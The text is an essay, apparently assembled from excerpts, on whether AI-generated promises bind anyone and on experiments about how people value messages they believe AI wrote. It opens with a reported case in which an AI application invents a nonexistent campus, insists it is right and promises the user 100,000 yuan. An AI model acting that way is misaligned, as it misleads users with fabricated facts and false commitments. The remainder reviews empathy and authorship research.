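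A Chinese court has ruled on whether a promise generated by an AI system is binding. In June 2025 a man surnamed Liang used an AI application to look up a university, and it described a campus that does not exist. When he objected, it generated replies maintaining that the information was correct, promising him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and advising him to sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court, according to City News Service. Liang sued the developer there for 9,999 yuan, and the court dismissed his claim in January 2026. It held that an AI system has no legal standing of its own and so cannot make a binding expression of intent, and that the developer had not authorised the system to express intent on its behalf, as Sixth Tone reports. Neither side appealed, and the judgment is final, according to the law firm Gowling WLG.

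The two decisions can be reconciled despite their different results. Air Canada had put a chatbot on its website to answer customers' questions about its fares, so Moffatt had good reason to take the answer as the airline's. The Chinese developer offered a general-purpose program, and it would be odd to think it had authorised the program to hand out 100,000 yuan. A commitment therefore needs a principal who has authorised whoever or whatever makes it, but the principal doesn't need to know the words. In the same way, a shop has to honour the prices its assistants quote within their authority. People who let agents spend their money are in the shop's position. For now, a user has to approve every purchase her dot makes, according to Keverenge.

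Guido Löhr, a philosopher in Amsterdam, thinks this leaves something out. His paper *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* builds on a 2004 idea from Andreas Matthias, who imagined a lift that learns from the traffic in an office building and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, so nobody seems to be responsible. Löhr says speech creates more personal responsibility gaps. If you promise to mow your neighbour's lawn, you owe it to her, and normally she, rather than anyone else on the street, is entitled to complain if you don't.

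Löhr imagines a future version of Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, described in its manual as needing a year to learn its owner's habits. The owner tells it to turn on the oven at six and comes home to a cold dinner. Amazon's technicians find nothing wrong, and the company points out that it sold him a device that makes mistakes while it learns. Philosophers such as Philip Nickel hold that a machine speaks on behalf of people or companies. Löhr agrees in the case of someone ordering chocolate through Alexa, because Amazon then owes the buyer the chocolate. But Amazon didn't promise to cook the owner's dinner, and Alexa seems unable to owe him anything. Löhr thinks we can't describe such exchanges without saying that Alexa promised, so he would broaden our notion of responsibility to cover some chatbots.

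The gap is real. The application told Liang he would get his money, but nobody owed it to him. The Hangzhou court still had no trouble describing what had happened. A program generated a sentence in the form of a promise, but no one made a promise. We can describe an actor who promises marriage on stage in the same way. Löhr's example is also too lenient on Amazon. A company that sells a device to take orders can't excuse every mistake by warning that there will be some, and Air Canada had to pay because it had not been careful enough. When a company has been careful and something still goes wrong, the customer has no one who owes him an apology, as someone normally would. It isn't clear that calling the chatbot responsible would fix this, since nothing would change for the chatbot.

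### Care

Vanderbilt's email contained little information and made no substantial promises, but students could reasonably expect it to show that someone at the university had thought about them.

Weirich calls the trouble "emotional outsourcing", handing an emotional task to someone or something else. She doubts that the absence of a human author is the main problem. A university usually starts a letter of sympathy by having somebody look at similar letters, much as a language model draws on earlier text. People also mind when the author is human but has no part in the relationship, as when a teenager's mother writes his apology or a university pays a freelancer to express its sympathy.

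She adds a case in which the sender did write every word. A man writes a love letter to his partner, breaks up with her, and sends the same letter to his next partner. He is the author and the principal, and he may mean all of it. The new partner will still feel cheated, because he wasn't thinking of her when he wrote it.

Weirich considers two explanations. She accepts that writing a message, such as a thank-you note, is part of what the message does. Working out how to thank someone is already a way of appreciating them, and a sender who delegates the writing misses some of that. The other explanation is that a chatbot's letter shows how formulaic these messages are. She rejects this as a moral objection because everyone relies on social scripts, and some neurodivergent people find it easier when the script is explicit.

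This is true, but writing isn't the only act that shows care. West's card buyers showed it by shopping. An administrator who spent the afternoon telephoning students from Michigan would have cared for them far more than a colleague who wrote a fine email in ten minutes and went home, even if ChatGPT had drafted the administrator's email. Weirich herself allows that using a chatbot may spare someone whom the subject would traumatise, and that people who can't find adequate words may ask for help because they care about the recipient. A sign of care therefore needs a person who has the recipient in mind, even if it has no author. A principal who never thought of the recipient is not enough.

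The recipient of a message can't see how long the sender spent on it. Schneier on Security argues that many institutions, from magazines to newspapers' letters pages, relied on the difficulty of writing to limit how much they received. That difficulty mattered in private letters too, because two thoughtful pages used to show that somebody had spent an hour on them. Now they may have taken a minute. The sender may care as much as before, but she has to find another way to show it. A personal detail used to work well, but it is less convincing when an AI agent has read her inbox.

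This may also explain why the line crediting ChatGPT didn't help Vanderbilt. A printed card's origin is just as clear, but recipients don't mind because they know someone still had to go out and choose it. The credit showed students how little time the email might have taken, and nothing else in it suggested that anyone had spent longer.

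## Experiments on how people value machine-written messages

The students who disliked Vanderbilt's email could have had several reasons at once: no person composed it, it may have taken only a minute to produce, and the university used a chatbot at all. Psychologists try to separate such reasons by keeping a message the same and changing what people believe about its source. They have studied onlookers, senders and recipients.

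### What onlookers think of the sender

*Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* (Claessens, Veitch and Everett, 2025) reports six studies in which 3,935 British participants judged people who hand tasks to programs like ChatGPT. The tasks included writing computer code, planning a day, apologising, and writing love letters and wedding vows. Participants thought less of people who used AI than of people who did the work themselves, and they thought less of the work too. The effect was much stronger for personal tasks than for practical ones. Participants saw someone who used AI for a personal message as less caring, less authentic, less trustworthy and lazier.

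According to the preprint, the researchers varied the task, the amount of help (AI as a tool, or AI doing the whole job) and whether the person acknowledged it. The University of Kent's summary of the research says participants still judged AI users harshly when they had finished the task themselves, given good reasons and been honest about using AI. Good writing did not prevent this either, according to Collins in *Using AI for love letters can backfire, new study finds*. These results suggest that participants objected to more than concealment or bad prose.

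Claessens and his co-authors think effort matters mainly for what it shows about the sender. When someone puts less effort into a personal message, people infer that the words are less the sender's own and that the sender cares less. West's card buyers reasoned similarly about shopping.

These participants were judging as outsiders, and a wife hearing her husband's vows knows far more about him than they could. Collins mentions a newlywed who wrote on Reddit that she was deeply hurt to discover her partner had used ChatGPT for his vows. Her case doesn't show how much of the hurt came from his use of ChatGPT and how much from finding out afterwards.

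Dorigoni and Giardino (2025), in *The illusion of empathy*, tested messages for the birth of a child and for a diagnosis of terminal illness, telling participants that a message came from a close friend, a florist, Google or ChatGPT. In one experiment, people rated the message before and after learning the source. In the other, they knew the source from the start, which avoids the risk that people who rate something twice feel they are supposed to change their minds. People rated messages highest when they attributed them to a close friend. Ratings of authenticity and moral respect fell furthest for ChatGPT.

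Part of the loss has nothing to do with machines, because a florist is human. People value a message about a dying relative less when it comes from somebody with no connection to the family. ChatGPT did worse than the florist, which suggests a further loss, though people may also have found it more natural for a florist to supply the words, since florists have long sold cards with flowers.

### What senders feel

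*Greed, Guilt, and Generative AI* (Hass, 2026), a doctoral dissertation in marketing, reports five experiments on people who use AI to write heartfelt messages. They felt guilty because they thought doing so was dishonest. The guilt was stronger when the message was for someone close and weaker when it was not delivered. TechRadar's *I write about AI for a living* quotes Hass's examples of such messages: birthday wishes, love letters, wedding vows and notes of appreciation.

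The result about undelivered messages helps show what people feel guilty about. A man who has a chatbot write a love letter and leaves it in a drawer has used AI as much as one who sends it, but he has misled nobody. If he feels less guilty than the sender, at least part of the sender's guilt is about misleading the recipient rather than using AI.

Hass also found guilt when a friend wrote the message on the sender's behalf. The friend may have worked hard on it, so neither technology nor a lack of effort by the writer can explain this guilt. Whether a friend or a machine composed the words, the sender puts her name to them and lets the recipient think they are hers. In an article for the general-audience website The Conversation, summarised in NYIT's *The Emotional Cost of AI-Written Messages* (2026), the marketing professor Colleen Kirk and her fellow researchers trace the guilt to a mismatch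 between who wrote the words and who takes the credit.

If they are right, a printed card should cause little guilt, because the recipient can see that the sender didn't write the verse. But concealment is probably not the only cause of guilt, since one of West's card buyers felt guilty about sending electronic cards, which didn't hide who had written them.

Senders and onlookers therefore seem to care about somewhat different things. Hass's senders felt guilty about dishonesty, but the Kent participants still thought less of people who were honest about using AI. Adding "I wrote this with ChatGPT" to a love letter might make the sender feel less guilty without improving anyone's opinion of the letter.

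### The same reply under two labels

In another group of experiments, someone describes a situation, often a sad one, and receives a reply either from a stranger or directly from a language model. Readers who do not know the source often prefer the model's reply. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) describes a study in which medical professionals compared doctors' and AI answers to questions on a Reddit forum, without knowing which was which. They preferred the AI answers in 78.6% of 585 cases and found them more empathetic.

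Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, gave people replies written by either AI or a person and sometimes misled them about which it was. AI replies made people feel more heard than human replies did, but believing that a reply came from AI made them feel less heard. Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, point out that the two effects roughly cancelled out, so when the labels were accurate, people felt equally heard and understood by AI and by other people.

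Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, used the same approach with conversation. Their 492 participants, all university students, took turns with an unseen partner answering increasingly personal questions, such as what their most treasured memory was. The participants thought the exchange was live, but the researchers had collected the partners' answers beforehand. Some came from students in a laboratory, and others from PaLM 2, an older Google model asked to invent six students and answer for them.

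Afterwards each participant showed how close they felt to the partner by picking one of nine pictures of two circles, which ranged from separate to almost completely overlapping. These are the average scores for the personal questions, on a scale from 1 to 9. Kleinert and colleagues report the figures for human-labelled partners, and the rest follow from their other averages.

| Who supplied the answers | Participants believed the partner was human | Participants believed the partner was an AI |
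|---|---|---|
| Students | 3.85 | about 3.7 |
| PaLM 2 | 4.48 | about 3.7 |

Among people who thought they were talking to a person, the model did better by 0.63 points. The students it invented talked more about themselves, their feelings and other people, which seems to have made participants feel closer to them. The model had no advantage with small talk. Its advantage also seems to disappear among people who thought they were talking to an AI, though this difference between the two groups could be chance. The overall effect of the label is better established. People felt less close to a partner they believed to be an AI than to one they believed to be a person (an average of 3.72 against 4.17), and wrote it shorter answers (about 182 words against 198).

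When the labels were accurate, real students scored 3.85 and the model scored about 3.7, a result similar to the tie that Yin and colleagues found. Closeness rose by about one point during the exchange even when people believed their partner was an AI.

The students the model portrayed had no memories, so a participant who felt close to one of them because of a story about a grandmother or a holiday was relying on a story about someone who did not exist. An ordinary reader would understand the story, but it would be false. People found the laboratory student's answers less engaging, but that student was describing a real life.

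For *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), Rubin, Li, Zimmerman and colleagues ran nine studies with 6,282 participants in which AI wrote every reply and only the label, human or AI, changed. People who thought a person had replied found the reply more empathic and supportive, and reported more positive and fewer negative feelings. The effect held for short and long replies, different delays and several language models. It came mainly from replies that emphasised sharing the person's feelings and caring about them. Some participants suspected, without prompting, that a supposedly human writer had used AI, and they also found the reply less empathic.

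The effects are real but not large. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, 1,050 people rated medical advice they believed came from a human doctor, from AI, or from a doctor using AI. Those who believed it came from a doctor alone rated its empathy 0.27 standard deviations (a measure of how widely ratings vary between people) higher than those who believed it came from AI. If ratings follow a bell curve, this means a randomly chosen person from the "doctor" group would give a higher rating than one from the "AI" group about 58% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The gap in Kleinert's experiment was about the same size, a quarter of a standard deviation.

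Wenger and colleagues had people choose between human and AI replies, knowing the source in advance. Participants imagined a situation, such as arriving at their parents' house to find that their father had died in his sleep, and then picked a reply from one of two accurately labeled decks of cards, "HUMAN" or "AI". In the first study, 152 people chose the human deck 57% of the time, yet they rated the AI replies 0.89 points higher on a seven-point scale. In a second study, 196 students behaved almost identically.

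Undergraduate assistants wrote the human replies in those two studies, 40 each, and some were probably dull. The third study used replies that earlier researchers had selected for quality, including some by crisis workers. The AI's lead in ratings shrank to about 0.2 points, and the 195 participants chose the human deck 62% of the time. People who seldom picked the AI deck also seldom rated its replies, so its ratings came disproportionately from people who were open to it. Still, participants saw a reply after every choice, so most had enough evidence to switch to the AI deck if they wanted only the best words, but few switched.

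### What the label changes

If people value the same words less when told that AI wrote them, the words' meaning in English can't explain the drop. Someone who learns that a chatbot wrote "Take it with food" still understands the instruction. The study of medical advice tested this directly by also asking participants how easy the advice was to understand. Labeling it as AI-written made no difference to those ratings, though it lowered ratings of empathy and reliability.

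Sentences that contain "I" are a partial exception, because what they say depends on who is speaking. "I was so sorry to read about your father" describes a person's sorrow if a person wrote it. If a chatbot wrote it, it describes the chatbot's sorrow, which most readers will think does not exist. The new label leaves each word with its ordinary meaning but changes what the whole sentence claims and whether the reader believes it. "It is hard to lose someone before you have said what you wanted to say" is equally true whether a person or a chatbot wrote it. This fits well with the finding by Rubin and colleagues that the label mattered most for replies about shared feeling, because the truth of those replies depends on the writer.

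These experiments don't settle whether a chatbot's words have meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who think readers only pretend they do, could say that participants pretended in both conditions and enjoyed it less when they knew they were pretending. But they would have to accept that the label did not affect how well people understood the advice. The label is more relevant to speaker meaning, because a person who sees "AI" may conclude that nobody was trying to comfort her.

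Researchers also use "meaning" in the sense that a job can be meaningful. Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026), in *When AI Does the Work*, showed 1,511 Americans and 2,117 Dutch people identical slogans for public health campaigns, attributed at random to AI or to a person. The attribution alone affected how much meaning participants found in the task and how much effort they would contribute. Meaning in this sense can change even when everyone agrees on what the slogans say.

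### Effort

Labeling a message "written by AI" changes several beliefs at once. The reader may conclude that nobody cared, that nobody made an effort, or that she was almost fooled, or she may simply dislike AI-written messages.

Wenger's participants rated the AI replies as more effortful than the human ones, by 0.61 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.78 in the second, but still preferred the human deck. This suggests that perceived effort was not all that mattered to them. They may have judged effort by how long and detailed a reply looked, since it is unclear what effort by a chatbot would be.

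In the second study, each extra point of perceived effort also went with one extra point of empathy for a human reply, but only 0.59 points for an AI reply. This is a correlation, and people may have credited a writer with more effort because they liked the reply. But the difference fits the suggestion by Claessens and his co-authors that readers treat effort as evidence that somebody cares, because a chatbot's thoroughness is poor evidence of that. A direct test would compare a sender who spends an evening rejecting and revising a chatbot's drafts with one who quickly writes two lines unaided. If recipients preferred the two lines, effort could not be the whole explanation.

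### Deception

Deception probably explains much of the guilt that senders feel, but it can't explain why an "AI" label lowers the value people place on a reply. In the experiments by Yin, Rubin and their colleagues, people who saw that label knew, or thought they knew, that the reply came from AI. Rubin's "human" replies all came from AI, so the participants who felt better were often the ones who had been deceived.

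The two kinds of experiment concern different relationships. A chatbot that replies under its own name isn't presented as anyone's friend, whereas a husband who reads out vows written by ChatGPT is speaking for himself. Hiding ChatGPT's role can make matters worse, and the Kent results suggest that admitting it doesn't fully solve the problem. It would help to compare the same vows in one experiment when they are written by the husband, written for him by a friend, taken from a book or generated by a chatbot, each with and without an admission of the source.

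### Distrust of AI

Some of the penalty looks like general distrust of AI. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Labeling a headline as AI-generated made people think it was less accurate and made them less willing to share it, even if it was true or a person had written it. People don't expect a headline to care about them, so a lack of care probably doesn't explain the effect. Altay and Gilardi attribute it to readers assuming that AI had produced the headlines entirely on its own.

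The medical study found a similar pattern. The AI label reduced perceived reliability by 0.28 standard deviations, about as much as it reduced perceived empathy. Advice labeled as coming from a doctor who had used AI did no better than advice labeled as coming from AI alone. It scored 0.26 lower on empathy and 0.29 lower on reliability than advice labeled as a doctor's alone. This is a problem for the idea that a text regains its value when a person checks it and stands behind it. The doctor may well have done both, but readers gave no credit for it. The label didn't specify how much the doctor had contributed, and readers may have assumed, like the headline readers, that it was very little.

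Distrust alone would not explain why the Kent participants were so much harder on love letters than on computer code, or why Rubin's effect was concentrated in replies about feeling. Nor would it easily explain why believing that a reply comes from AI sometimes makes people feel better. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026), in *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, ran six studies with 3,341 American adults on support after small unpleasant experiences, such as a rude remark. In some studies people only imagined the situation, and in others they discussed something that had happened to them.

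Participants feared judgment less when the supporter was an AI, and this improved how they felt afterwards. They also expected little empathy from an AI, so it was more likely than a person to exceed their expectations, which led them to rate its support as more effective. A pilot study with 199 people had tested whether people expect different things from AI and from humans.

Raveendhran and Foulk attribute both benefits to people's belief that AI doesn't feel. That belief makes an AI's "I was so sorry" hard to credit, but it also makes it easier to admit something embarrassing, such as having cried in the office toilets over a colleague's joke. Their studies measured the immediate effects of brief support from a stranger or co-worker at a distance, so they do not show that anyone would rather hear from an AI than from a close friend after a death. They do show that an AI label can add value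 when the recipient would prefer that nobody was there to think badly of them.

### Whether the effect will wear off

Business correspondents stopped minding typewritten letters, and people may likewise stop minding AI. Wakslak, quoted in Labroots (2024), cautions that the effects may change. Raveendhran and Foulk expect that people's assumptions about AI may shift with experience, which could reduce both the penalties and the benefits they found. Low expectations are easy for AI to exceed today, but this will be harder once people expect more.

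Some evidence suggests that the preference for human messages will outlast the novelty of AI. Collins recalls that a character in George Bernard Shaw's 1898 play *Candida* jokes about a machine for producing love letters and then wonders whether its letters would mean anything, so the doubt predates ChatGPT. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a 2026 review, still finds that people rate AI's words higher when they do not know the source than when they believe AI wrote them, and that they prefer human empathy even if they have to wait for it. However, the studies cover only a few years, during which the models changed greatly. To measure whether the effect is fading, researchers would have to repeat the same experiment at intervals with comparable people. Comparing frequent and occasional users in a single year is easier but less reliable, because people who dislike AI are less likely to use it.

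Most everyday messages have no label showing whether the sender used AI. In *Blissful AIgnorance* (2025), 647 participants judged people by their written messages, with varying amounts of information about whether the sender had used AI. Unless they knew for certain that the sender had used it, they judged the sender favourably, even when the researchers drew attention to the possibility. Participants mostly did not suspect AI use, although 46% of them had used such tools for their own messages within the past two weeks.

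For now, a sender who doesn't mention using a chatbot usually gets credit for writing the message, so experiments that disclose the source probably overstate how much using AI hurts senders in practice. This may not last. Rubin's participants gave lower ratings to a supposedly human reply when they suspected AI help, and Hebrew University's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* quotes one of the researchers, Perry, who fears that messages will stop seeming sincere as people come to assume that AI wrote all of them. In that case, getting used to chatbot messages would not restore their value. A woman who spent an hour writing to a bereaved friend would also lose something, because her friend could no longer tell that she had made that effort.
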